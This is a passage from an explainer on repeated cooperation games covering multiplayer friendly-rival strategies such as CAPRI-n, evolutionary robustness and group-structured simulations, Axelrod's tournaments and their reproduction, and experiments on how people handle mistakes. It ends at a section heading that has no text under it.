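With three players and ρ = 1.8, each token contributed returns 0.6 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.6. Dividing these amounts by 0.4 gives a three-player donation game in which a cooperator loses 1 and each of the other two gains 1.5.

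| | Both others cooperate | One other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Alice defects** | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

As before, full cooperation earns everyone 2 and full defection earns everyone 0. Alice and Bob always receive the same amount from Charlie, so the gap between them depends only on their own moves:

Bob's total lead over Alice = 2.5 × (his defections − hers).

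In a group, a rival strategy never lets any co-player earn more than its user. If it also cooperates with its own kind, then when everyone uses it, no player can gain by being the only one to switch, by the same argument as with two players. That argument doesn't cover two players who switch together, but the rival guarantee does. If Alice keeps using the strategy, she must earn no less than either of them, even if they conspire against her.

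### What changes with a third player

Alice can no longer punish Bob without hurting Charlie, who loses 1.5 points each time Alice defects. Charlie also has to decide whether Alice is correcting Bob's mistake or taking advantage of both of them.

We can extend TFT-ATFT to three players by having each player treat the other two as a single opponent who defects whenever either of them does. Suppose all three use this version and Alice defects by accident.

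| | Slip | Next round | Next | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Bob** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **Charlie** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

Alice makes amends as she would with one co-player. If Bob were her only co-player, he would copy her cooperation in the fourth round and the quarrel would end. But Bob and Charlie have just seen each other defect, so they keep defecting against each other. Alice then stops cooperating too. Murase and Baek call this the observer effect.

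Randomising doesn't give Alice the protection she needs either. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) studies a group version of tit-for-tat (TFT) called proportional TFT. Its user cooperates with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the last round. This guarantees the user the group's average payoff, but some co-players can still do better than average. If Bob always defects and Charlie always cooperates, Alice cooperates half the time. On average, she gets 1 per round, Bob gets 2.25 and Charlie gets −0.25. Bob can get 1.25 more than Alice because Charlie gets 1.25 less than her.

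A generous strategy that is a partner in the two-player game can stop being one in a larger group. One example is the generous strategy with χ = 2, whose user falls short of the full-cooperation payoff by twice as much as the opponent does. With three players, its group version lets a constant defector earn exactly 2, the same as by cooperating. With four or more, the defector earns more than 2. Hilbe and colleagues show that strategies must be less generous in larger groups to remain partners.

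#### Partners in groups of any size

Players who want only a partner strategy can still find a simple one. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) propose "all-or-none" strategies. A player using one cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or nobody did. With two players and k = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift. If someone defects by mistake, everyone defects for the next k rounds and then cooperates again.

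When errors are rare, an all-or-none strategy is an equilibrium if k, the number of rounds it remembers, is at least the gain from a single defection divided by the loss from a round of mutual defection. Here that ratio is 1/2, so remembering one round is enough. This is true for any group size, as long as each cooperator still gives the others a total of 3.

But a constant defector exploits the whole group every second round when k = 1. With three players, the defector averages 1.5 and the others 0.25 each. So it is the rival role that requires extra memory in larger groups.

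### Why n players must remember at least n rounds

In 2018, Murase and Baek proved that a strategy for n players needs at least n rounds of memory to be both efficient and defensible. They did this by comparing how hard it is to leave full defection with how hard it is to leave full cooperation.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie are all defecting, and Charlie cooperates by accident. Alice still sees Bob defecting, and he might always defect, so she has to keep defecting to protect herself. Bob has to do the same because he still sees Alice defecting. In a group of n, at least n − 1 players must cooperate by accident before the remaining player can safely join in.

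If each player slips with probability e, the probability of this happening in a given round is at most of order eⁿ⁻¹. To cooperate nearly all the time, the players must leave full cooperation much more rarely than that, so their cooperation has to survive any combination of n − 1 slips. A defensible strategy that repairs k slips needs more than k rounds of memory, as shown for two players, so here it needs at least n rounds.

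A search confirmed the result for three players. If Alice remembers two rounds and treats her co-players alike, she has 2⁴⁰ deterministic strategies to choose from, about 1.1 trillion. Murase and Baek found that 3,483,008 of them are defensible, but none of those is efficient. The best of these keep a group fully cooperating about one-eighth of the time, because two slips are enough to end cooperation and it takes two more to restore it.

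### Three players with three rounds of memory

When strategies can remember three rounds, their number rises to about 5 × 10⁸⁶, far too many to search. Murase and Baek instead started with 256 of the best two-round strategies, which also exploit unconditional cooperators. They used the third round to repair the double slips that had defeated these strategies, by having them cooperate after 15 particular records. All 256 modified strategies are friendly rivals.

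Each strategy, written out in full, is a list of 512 moves. Murase and Baek later reduced the simplest one to ten internal states, with labels such as trust, distrust, apology and despair. If Bob defects by mistake, Alice and Charlie distrust him and defect once. He cooperates in that round as an apology, and all three return to trust.

In another state, Alice tests whether her co-players are naive. Suppose Bob defects by mistake and Charlie, who should punish him, mistakenly cooperates. Charlie now looks to Alice like an unconditional cooperator, so she defects once more. Bob and Charlie punish her, she accepts the punishment, and cooperation resumes. If they really were unconditional cooperators, she would keep alternating between defection and cooperation, with an average payoff of 2.5 to their 1.25, until the next mistake.

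### CAPRI-n

Murase and Baek couldn't search for strategies in larger groups, so they built one by reasoning. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, they extended the five rules of two-player CAPRI to any number of players. Their strategy, CAPRI-n, uses the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is five rounds for three players and seven for four.

| Rule | When it applies | Alice's next move |
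|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Everyone cooperated in the last round | C |
| Accept | Since the last full cooperation, nobody has defected more often than Alice | C |
| Punish | Since the last full cooperation, someone has defected more often than Alice | D |
| Recover | Everyone defected in every remembered round, except that all but one player cooperated in the latest | C |
| Otherwise | Any other record | D |

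The "accept" and "punish" rules apply only while the players still remember a round of full cooperation. As a safeguard, Alice doesn't cooperate under the first two rules if two players' defection counts over the remembered rounds differ by n or more.

#### Repairing one slip

Suppose all three players use CAPRI-3 and Alice defects by accident.

| | Slip | Next round | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
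| **Bob** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Charlie** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Defections so far (Alice, Bob, Charlie)** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Counting defections solves the observer problem, because Bob doesn't need to know why Charlie defected in the second round. Each player has now defected once since they last all cooperated, so their counts are equal and all three cooperate under the "accept" rule. Each loses 2 points compared with steady cooperation, the same as in a two-player repair.

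The players can repair a missed punishment in the same way. If Bob forgets to defect in the second round, his count is one lower than the others'. He defects in the third round while they cooperate, and the counts are equal again.

#### Repairing a second slip

The hardest double error to repair is one in which a player slips again just as cooperation is about to return.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
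|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Defects (slip) | Cooperates | Defects (slip) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Bob** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Charlie** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Defections so far (Alice, Bob, Charlie)** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

When the players choose their moves for round 5, the last round in which they all cooperated was the one before Alice's first slip, five rounds ago and just within memory. If they remembered only four rounds, they would have no starting point for the count, and the "otherwise" rule would keep them all defecting. In general, n − 1 slips of this kind take 2(n − 1) rounds to repair, and the players must also remember the round of full cooperation that came before, so they need 2n − 1 rounds of memory.

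#### Why nobody can get ahead

Alice cooperates only under the "cooperate", "accept" and "recover" rules. If Bob defects from full cooperation, he gains 2.5 points on her, but she defects from the next round on, and he can't gain on her while she defects. Under the "accept" rule, she cooperates again only once she has defected at least as often as he has, which means that she has won the points back. Under the "recover" rule, unless she slipped herself, she has just defected while both co-players cooperated, so she has again won the points back.

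If play starts from full cooperation and Alice makes no mistakes, neither co-player can therefore ever get more than 2.5 points ahead of her, even with the other's help. When Bob always defected and Charlie always cooperated, Bob beat the proportional TFT player by 1.25 points per round. If Alice plays CAPRI-3 against the same pair, she soon starts defecting every round. She and Bob then earn 1.5 points each per round, while Charlie loses 1.

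#### A race between two rare events

When everyone uses CAPRI-n and no one makes an error, the players always settle into either full cooperation or full defection. They leave full defection when n − 1 of them cooperate by mistake in the same round, which has a probability of about neⁿ⁻¹, where e is the error rate. They leave full cooperation only after at least n errors close together, which has a probability of order eⁿ. As errors become rarer, leaving cooperation becomes less likely relative to leaving defection, so the share of time in full cooperation approaches 100%. For an error rate of one in 10,000, Murase and Baek calculated shares of 99.9% for two players, 99.7% for three and 97.8% for four.

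### What larger groups have to pay

The next table shows how the demands of CAPRI-n grow. The last column assumes that each player slips in 1% of moves.

| Players | Fewest rounds any friendly rival needs | Rounds CAPRI-n uses | Possible records | Average wait to leave full defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 64 | 50 rounds |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 32,768 | 3,300 rounds |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 268 million | 250,000 rounds |
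| 5 | 5 | 9 | 35 trillion | 20 million rounds |

The strategy takes less mental effort than the number of records suggests, because a player mostly needs the latest moves and a count of each person's defections. For four or more players, the proofs don't settle whether another strategy could work with fewer than 2n − 1 rounds.

The wait to escape full defection is a more serious problem. No strategy that is safe against constant defectors can avoid it, since at least n − 1 players have to slip before the group can escape. More accurate players fall into full defection less often but stay there longer. Three players who each slip once in 10,000 moves wait about 33 million rounds, so a real group might never get out.

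In a larger group, slips can also combine in more ways to break cooperation. Murase and Baek suggest that if the number of ways grows as n^τ for n players, with τ above 1, then an error rate of e limits cooperation to groups smaller than roughly (1/e)^(1/(τ − 1)). They don't know the value of τ. With a 1% error rate, the limit would be about 100 players if τ were 2, but only about 10 if it were 3.

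Finally, all the players must see every move correctly, or their counts will differ. Suppose three CAPRI-3 players are cooperating and Alice misreads one of Bob's moves as a defection. She punishes him, he and Charlie punish her, and they disagree about whose turn it is to cooperate until the last round of full cooperation drops out of their memory. Within six rounds, all three are defecting. Like two CAPRI players, they can then recover only by cooperating accidentally, but at a 1% slip rate this takes three players about 3,300 rounds, compared with 50 for two.

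## Does evolution favour strategies that are both?

A strategy that is both a partner and a rival is hard to displace in a population of any size, but strategies that arise at random are rarely both. In large, well-mixed populations, strategies that are only partners can sustain cooperation. Being both matters most when players compete within small groups and copy successful outsiders.

### How a strategy spreads

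In the standard model, each of N players has a strategy and plays the repeated game with all the others. From time to time, one player compares payoffs with another. If the first averages πX and the second averages πY, the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[σ(πX − πY)]),

where σ is the strength of selection. With σ = 1, a player who earns 1 copies a player who earns 2 with probability 0.73, and the better-paid player copies the other with probability 0.27. Less successful strategies can therefore spread by luck.

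Occasionally a player tries a new strategy, called a mutant. Most models assume mutants are so rare that each one either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next appears.

In a population of N players, a mutant that earns as much as everyone else takes over with probability 1/N, because chance alone determines whose strategy eventually spreads to everyone. A strategy is evolutionarily robust if no mutant can take over a population of its users with probability above 1/N. Evolutionary stability is stricter because it requires every mutant to be at a disadvantage while it is rare. Murase and Baek consider this requirement too strong.

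### Why friendly rivals are robust

Suppose the residents of a population use a friendly rival strategy and a mutant appears. Let w be what a resident earns against another resident, x what a resident earns against a mutant, y what a mutant earns against a resident, and z what a mutant earns against another mutant. When errors are rare:

- w ≥ z, because residents earn R from each other, and no two users of the same strategy can average more than that.
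- w ≥ y, because the residents' strategy is a partner.
- x ≥ y, because it is also a rival.

The mutant's chance of taking over, ρ, follows from

1/ρ = 1 + exp(σA₁) + exp(σA₂) + … + exp(σA_(N−1)),

where Aᵢ adds up the residents' payoff advantage as the number of mutants grows from 1 to i. Writing out the average payoffs and regrouping them gives

Aᵢ = i/(2(N − 1)) × [(i − 1)(w − z) + 2(N − 1 − i)(w − y) + (i + 1)(x − y)].

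None of the three terms in the square brackets can be negative, so each exponential is at least 1. Including the 1 in front, the sum has N terms that are each at least 1, so 1/ρ is at least N and ρ is at most 1/N. Murase and Baek reach the same result by putting a lower bound on the whole sum. This result holds for every population size and strength of selection.

The formula also shows why the importance of each role depends on population size. In a population of two, i can only be 1 and the first two terms vanish, so only the rival condition matters. When a single mutant appears in a large population, w − y has by far the greatest weight, so being a partner matters most.

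Suppose a single player who always defects appears among users of win-stay lose-shift or CAPRI, the friendly rival with three rounds of memory. The table gives the defector's chance of taking over in the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, when errors are rare and σ = 1.

| Population size | Chance if payoffs were equal | Against win-stay lose-shift | Against CAPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 50% |
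| 10 | 10% | 11% | 0.009% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.03% | Practically zero |

Win-stay lose-shift is a partner but not a rival. In a population of N players, it keeps the defector's chance of taking over at or below 1/N for every strength of selection only if N is at least 14.

Mutants can earn more than friendly rivals once they become common. Suppose the mutants recognise and cooperate with each other, while mutants and friendly rivals always defect against one another. Whichever strategy has more users then earns more. But the mutants start as a minority, and their disadvantage before they reach half the population is at least as large as their advantage afterwards. Their chance of taking over a population of N players therefore stays below 1/N.

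Robustness doesn't protect a strategy from neutral drift. In a population of N, a mutant that earns the same as the residents has a 1/N chance of taking over, or one in 50 in a population of 50. The proof also applies only as the error rate approaches zero. At a fixed error rate, an opponent may gain slightly by deviating from a partner strategy, which can push the mutant's chance of taking over a little above 1/N.

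### When one role is enough

Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolution among reactive strategies, which respond only to the co-player's last move. A population of 50 began with everyone defecting, and ten million mutants appeared one after another, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. A random strategy has no chance of being exactly a partner or a rival, so they counted strategies within 0.1 of either set.

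The population spent far more time near these two sets than it would have by chance. Partners did best when the benefit of cooperation was high, the population was large and errors were rare. Rivals did best in the opposite conditions. In similar simulations with memory-one strategies, rivals also did best when the game lasted only a few rounds.

A higher benefit helps partners because more strategies then qualify as partners. For example, generous tit-for-tat (TFT) can forgive more often and still be a partner. A higher benefit also increases the number of starting strategies from which evolution leads towards a partner.

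Population size, by contrast, doesn't affect which strategies are partners. But small populations favour spite, meaning behaviour that lowers other players' payoffs even if it also lowers one's own. If only two players compete, each can succeed by making the other do worse. In a large population, harming one opponent hardly changes a player's standing, and earning a lot from everyone else matters more.

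Large populations don't guarantee cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues cite a theorem by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, who showed that when future rounds aren't discounted, every partner strategy is robust in the limit of a large population. So are some strategies whose users defect against each other and some whose users take turns cooperating. An evolving population can therefore spend long periods in mutual cooperation, mutual defection or alternation.

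### CAPRI, supplied and unsupplied

Murase and Baek have tested friendly rivals in two sets of simulations, with apparently conflicting results.

| | 2020 | 2023, well-mixed | 2023, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where mutants come from** | 121 reactive strategies, plus CAPRI as 1% of mutants | Deterministic strategies with up to three rounds of memory | The same |
| **Who plays whom** | Everyone plays everyone | Everyone plays everyone | 1,000 separate groups of two |
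| **Usual error rate** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **Friendly rivals** | CAPRI dominates in most settings | About 0.1% of the population | Dominant if mutation is frequent enough |

In their 2020 simulations, Murase and Baek usually set the population size at 50 and the benefit at three times the cost. They varied each of these and the error rate in turn. CAPRI crowded out the reactive strategies over almost the whole range they tested. TFT-ATFT, the friendly rival with two rounds of memory, also became common when mutants could adopt it instead of CAPRI, but CAPRI did better when both were available.

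CAPRI appeared among the mutants only slightly more often than any one of the 121 reactive strategies, each of which made up about 0.8% of mutants. The simulations therefore offer good evidence that CAPRI can beat reactive strategies once it exists, but they do not show that evolution would produce it or that it would beat other strategies with three rounds of memory.

CAPRI was less common in a population of two and at an error rate of 1 in 100,000. With only two players, it ties with "always defect", so which of them survives is a matter of chance. At very low error rates, it also comes close to tying with generous TFT. A generous player can lead a CAPRI player out of mutual defection by cooperating twice in a row. If the generous player forgives one defection in ten, this takes more than a hundred rounds on average, which lowers payoffs substantially when errors are common but hardly matters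 when they are very rare. Murase and Baek found that CAPRI was still the most common single strategy at the lowest error rate, though the partners together outnumbered it.

#### Leaving discovery to chance

In 2023, Murase and Baek stopped specially introducing CAPRI as a mutant. For each mutant, they first chose how many of its own moves and how many of the co-player's moves it could remember, from zero to three of each. They then picked at random from the strategies that needed exactly that much memory. Had they skipped the first step and picked from all 18 quintillion strategies, simple ones such as TFT and "always defect" would almost never have appeared.

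Friendly rivals were still very rare among the mutants. Under this procedure, about one mutant in 130,000 is one of the eight friendly rivals with two rounds of memory. The share is far lower among strategies that need all three rounds of both players' moves.

In a well-mixed population, the results looked much like those with only one round of memory. Efficient strategies that were not rivals did best when both the benefit and the population were large. Otherwise, inefficient rivals prevailed. Friendly rivals were more common than expected by chance, but made up only about one part in a thousand. With a benefit of 1.5 times the cost, they sometimes took over for a while, then disappeared.

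Longer memory could reduce cooperation. With a benefit of 6 and a population of eight, players cooperated almost all the time if they could remember only one round, but about 80% of the time if they could remember three. Win-stay lose-shift is safe when players remember one round, because any memory-one strategy that exploits it cooperates poorly with copies of itself. When they remember three, mutants like CAPRI can appear, which exploit win-stay lose-shift and also cooperate with each other.

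### Why small groups make the difference

Murase and Baek then divided the population into 1,000 groups of two. Each player played only with the other member of their group but could copy strategies from other groups. Copying was much faster within groups than between them, so a new strategy either spread to both members of a group or disappeared from it before another arrived.

For a strategy to spread between groups, an outsider must first want to copy it, which depends on how well its users do in their own group. After copying it, the outsider must then do at least as well as the other member of the new group.

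The next table applies Murase and Baek's formulas to the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. They set the strength of selection at 15 both within and between groups.

| Group's strategy | Outsider's strategy | Chance of copying the outsider | Chance the copy then takes over | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Almost 1 | About 10⁻¹³ | About 10⁻¹³ |
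| Win-stay lose-shift | Always defect | About 10⁻¹³ | Almost 1 | About 10⁻¹³ |
| Always defect | CAPRI | Almost 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| CAPRI | Always defect | About 10⁻¹³ | 1/2 | About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A player in a defecting pair earns 0 and copies an outsider who earns 2 with win-stay lose-shift. But the new user then falls behind the other member, who still defects, and soon returns to defection. Win-stay lose-shift therefore keeps entering defecting pairs without taking them over. Defection doesn't spread by imitation either, because players who earn 2 have no reason to copy someone who earns 0. As a result, when players could remember only one round, the two kinds of strategy coexisted and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level.

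CAPRI attracts imitators for the same reason as win-stay lose-shift, but it doesn't fall behind a defector. It takes over the pair half the time, and its users then earn 2 each. If it fails, another player can copy it later. Friendly rivals can spread through the whole population in this way. In simulations with three rounds of memory, cooperation came close to 100%, and two rounds of memory gave similar results.

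The size of the benefit made little difference, because imitation within a pair depends mainly on which player is ahead, and a friendly rival is never behind, whatever the benefit. But in a well-mixed population, the benefit strongly affected whether cooperation survived.

Dividing a population into groups does not generally increase cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, an earlier study of memory-one strategies, found more cooperation than in well-mixed populations only when the benefit of cooperation was small. Division reduces the effective number of competitors, which favours spite. Friendly rivals can withstand this pressure because they are already rivals.

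This process also differs from the usual form of group selection, in which groups compete and successful ones replace others. Here, groups never compete directly. Each player only compares payoffs and copies others, yet the population comes to use strategies that prevent anyone else from getting ahead. Murase and Baek suggest this could help explain why people dislike earning less than others. Their players act as if they cared about relative payoffs, although only a player's own payoff drives copying.

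### How mutation protects friendly rivals

Friendly rivals dominated the grouped population only when mutation was frequent enough. Murase and Baek measured the share of strategies entering a group that came from mutation rather than from copying other groups. This share had to be above roughly 1 in 1,000 when there were 1,000 groups, and above about 1 in 100 when there were 100.

The main threat to CAPRI comes from efficient strategies that are not rivals. Some of them always return to cooperation with CAPRI and earn the same payoff, so they can replace it by neutral drift, with a probability of about 1/M in a population of M groups. Rivals can then exploit them, and cooperation becomes less secure.

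Frequent mutation prevents this by introducing rivals while the lenient strategies are still scarce. The rivals beat the lenient strategies in their own groups but have no such advantage over friendly rivals. With too little mutation, the lenient strategies have time to spread before rivals appear. In one simulation where only 1 in 10,000 arrivals came from mutation, a friendly rival held the majority for about 350 million steps before an efficient strategy replaced it. Rivals then began to spread, and because friendly rivals are so rare, another one would probably take a long time to appear.

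Lower mutation did not always end cooperation. When players strongly preferred to copy successful outsiders, other efficient strategies took over and cooperation stayed high. When that preference was ten times weaker, rivals benefited more from lower mutation.

The players also evolved to remember more of the co-player's moves than of their own. When friendly rivals were common, memory of the co-player approached the maximum of three rounds, twice the average expected without selection. But the model included no penalty for longer memory.

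There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The groups existed from the start, so the model leaves out how they formed. A mutant could also jump from "always defect" to a complicated three-round strategy in one step, although people might be more likely to make small changes. Every strategy was also deterministic. If players can randomise, a randomly chosen strategy has no chance of being a friendly rival, because some of a friendly rival's probabilities must be exactly 0 or 1. Murase and Baek expect strategies close to friendly rivals to succeed instead, but they haven't tested this.

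### More memory makes partners easier to find

For players who can randomise, longer memory makes it easier to find strategies that are only partners. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* studies strategies that respond to the co-player's last n moves. In the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, a strategy that remembers two moves is a partner if it meets three conditions:

- It always cooperates after two cooperations.
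- After one cooperation and one defection, it cooperates with an average probability of at most 5/6 across the two possible orders.
- After two defections, it cooperates with a probability of at most 2/3.

These conditions leave much more room than those for a rival, which must never cooperate after two defections.

We can compare partners with "defector" strategies, whose users defect against each other in a Nash equilibrium. Among strategies that always cooperate after full cooperation, two-thirds are partners if players remember one move and 63% if they remember two. Among strategies that always defect after full defection, the same increase in memory reduces the share of defector strategies from one-third to less than 2%. Partners therefore go from twice as common as defector strategies to 34 times as common. The study found that this advantage keeps growing with longer memory, provided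 the cost of cooperation is low enough compared with the benefit.

In its simulations of 100 players, cooperation rose and fell with the share of partners. When players remembered two moves, the strategies that evolved also tended to punish a recent defection more strongly than an older one. The equilibrium conditions don't require this, since they depend only on the average of the two responses. But random mutants are never perfect partners, and imperfect partners resist invasion better if they punish immediately.

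### What large populations can achieve

Most of these simulations used small populations or assumed that mutants were extremely rare. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) relaxed both assumptions. In each generation of its main simulations, 1,000 players each met about two opponents, and 1% of players adopted a new strategy.

Strategies could randomise, but for each situation a mutant had a one-in-three chance of almost always cooperating and a one-in-three chance of almost always defecting. Otherwise, its probability of cooperating was chosen at random. No player could cooperate or defect with complete certainty, which had the same effect as an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

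Nowak tested 289 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, stag hunts and harmony games (where cooperation is always the better move). With two rounds of memory, populations reached the highest possible average payoff in every game. They came to cooperate steadily or take turns, whichever gave the higher payoff. With one round of memory, they did as well in every prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony game, but often got stuck at a lower payoff in the snowdrift game.

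In the donation game, populations of 1,000 and 10,000 maintained high cooperation even when the cost was as much as 99.7% of the benefit, but cooperation collapsed at 99.8%. Populations of 100 did much worse, and many of their prisoner's dilemmas ended in low payoffs.

The difference again involves mutation and drift. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards strategies that are too lenient. In a large population, frequent mutation keeps strategies diverse, which slows this drift. When the cost of cooperation was 95% of the benefit, a population of 1,000 stayed cooperative for up to about 50,000 generations at a time, around 2.5 times as long as when mutation was very rare. In a population of 100, more mutation only shortened these periods. Moderate mutation also helped populations of every size escape from defection, because it introduced more strategies like TFT that could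 start a cooperative cluster.

Mutation and selection help only up to a point. Too much mutation prevents any successful strategy from becoming established. Very strong selection can trap a population in defection, because escaping requires some luck. Populations also solved far fewer of the games without the bias towards extreme probabilities.

### Is rivalry needed?

Nowak's results suggest that cooperation in a large population doesn't require rivalry. In the prisoner's dilemma, memory-one strategies, which remember only the previous round, were enough to produce payoffs close to the maximum. Memory-one rivals could not have produced these payoffs, because two players using such a strategy cooperate in at most half of all rounds when errors are rare.

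Friendly rivals can't explain most of the results with two rounds of memory either, because random mutation in Nowak's main simulations would produce a close match to one of the eight deterministic friendly rivals only about twice in a million generations. They also can't explain the games where taking turns gives the highest payoff, since players who use them cooperate steadily.

However, partners have to become stricter as the cost of cooperation approaches the benefit. When the cost is 95% of the benefit, generous TFT is a partner only if it forgives fewer than 5% of defections. At 99.7%, the limit is 0.3%. Such a strategy is close to TFT and gives a defector very little compared with the benefit. But mutual cooperation also earns very little at these costs, so the defector can still earn almost as much as a cooperator.

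Rivalry may matter more if players can't randomise. Nowak also ran simulations in which every strategy was as close to deterministic as the error rate allowed. These populations failed to reach the highest payoff in the prisoner's dilemma when strategies remembered one round, but reached it in all the games when they remembered two.

In the most severe of these dilemmas, a deterministic memory-two strategy has to be a rival to be a secure partner. Suppose Bob finds a loop of moves that gains him points on Alice. Compared with steady cooperation, he gains c each time he exploits her, loses b each time she exploits him, and loses b − c in each round of mutual defection. The shortest such loops visit each of Alice's 16 records at most once. They therefore contain at most four rounds of mutual defection and at most three in which she exploits him. He exploits her at least once more than she exploits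 him, so his total gain over steady cooperation is at least

c − 7(b − c).

If the cost is more than 7/8 of the benefit, this is positive. In that case, any strategy that lets Bob get ahead repeatedly also lets him earn more than R, so only a defensible strategy can stop him from profiting.

Nowak's 289 games include a donation game whose cost is 8/9 of the benefit. In the deterministic version, about 1,200 mutants in a million generations would be friendly rivals, which gives them many chances to spread. They are therefore a plausible explanation for sustained cooperation there, but a changing mix of other strategies could also sustain it, and Nowak doesn't report how many friendly rivals the population contained.

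## What have tournaments and experiments with people shown?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) won two computer tournaments without outscoring any opponent head-to-head, but it does much worse when programs make mistakes. When mistakes are possible, people tend to overlook a first defection, and they cooperate more if they can see what the other player intended. People also resist programs that always outscore them, even when resisting costs them money.

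### Winning without beating anyone

In 1980, Robert Axelrod reported on two tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score in both.

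Hilbe and colleagues point out that TFT didn't win a single match. It never can, since the best it can do is draw level. But Axelrod ranked programs by their total payoff. Suppose TFT and "always defect" play matches of 151 rounds:

| Match | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| TFT against "always defect" | 150 | 155 |
| TFT against TFT | 453 | 453 |
| "Always defect" against "always defect" | 151 | 151 |

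"Always defect" never loses a match, but TFT gains far more from meeting its own kind than it loses to a defector.

Axelrod credited TFT's success to the fact that it was never the first to defect, retaliated, forgave, was simple, and wasn't designed to outscore its opponent. But its success also depended on which programs entered. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it.

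### Running the second tournament again

The final code that ran the second tournament has been lost, but the 63 programs that competed in it still exist. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the programs working again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices.

TFT won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won 31%, so with different luck it could have won the original tournament. It plays much like TFT but can escape from mutual defection and from alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems random or very uncooperative, and if so it switches to defecting. The original runner-up fell to 12th place. Knight and colleagues had corrected a bug in its code that could carry a count over from one match to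 the next.

The researchers then added up to four newer strategies at a time from a library of 209, in almost 79 million combinations. TFT still came first in 61% to 85% of these tournaments, depending on how many strategies they added. The original field suited TFT well because programs cooperated in 75% of moves, and many entrants knew that TFT had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with it.

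TFT did worse when the field changed more or when programs made mistakes:

| Field | Chance of a mistake per move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 | None | TFT wins most often |
| Original 63, plus strategies from a 2012 tournament | None | A generous zero-determinant strategy wins; TFT is fourth |
| All 272 strategies | None | Best original entry is Borufsen's, in 16th place |
| Original 63 | 1% | Borufsen's program is 10th, and TFT is lower |
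| All 272 strategies | 1% | Best original entry is 5th |
| All 272 strategies | 5% | Best original entry is 3rd |

The theory predicts TFT's decline under noise. In the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, two TFT players who make mistakes in 1% of moves each average only 1.31 per round over 151 rounds, compared with 2 without mistakes. Some of the more complicated original programs had gained little from their extra rules in 1980, but did well once mistakes made those rules useful. The test is a little unfair to the other programs, because Axelrod's entrants had no reason to prepare for mistakes.

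#### What happens to Axelrod's advice?

Computers had trained 11 of the top 16 strategies in the full tournament without mistakes. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but exploited weaker ones. Knight and colleagues say that they fit a newer set of recommendations better than Axelrod's:

- Be a little envious.
- Don't defect first if there are no mistakes or the game is long.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, but retaliate readily in short games and be generous when there are mistakes.
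- Don't be afraid to be clever.
- Adjust to how cooperative the other players are.

This keeps Axelrod's advice to reciprocate but drops his advice to be simple and not to be envious. In the original field with 1% noise, for example, the winner cooperated in 61% of moves, below the average of 65% and TFT's 70%.

However, a strategy can be a rival without exploiting weak opponents, as TFT shows. A tournament also doesn't reward a strategy for being a rival. The generous strategy that finished ahead of TFT in the second row of the table lets its opponents outscore it, but it loses fewer points to long runs of mutual retaliation.

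### How people deal with mistakes

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Each participant played around ten games, each with a new partner. In the main version, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they faced the same problem as Alice when Bob defects.

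A player who cooperated always lost 2 points, and the amount the partner gained varied. The table shows behaviour in the last four games, when people had some experience.

| Benefit divided by cost | Chance of a mistake | Moves that were cooperative | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
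| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call players lenient if they don't punish the first defection, and forgiving if they punish but later cooperate again. Mistakes made people more lenient, and many participants said they had assumed the first defection was an accident. People were much less patient when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost. Defecting in every round is the only Nash equilibrium in that version.

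#### Which strategies paid?

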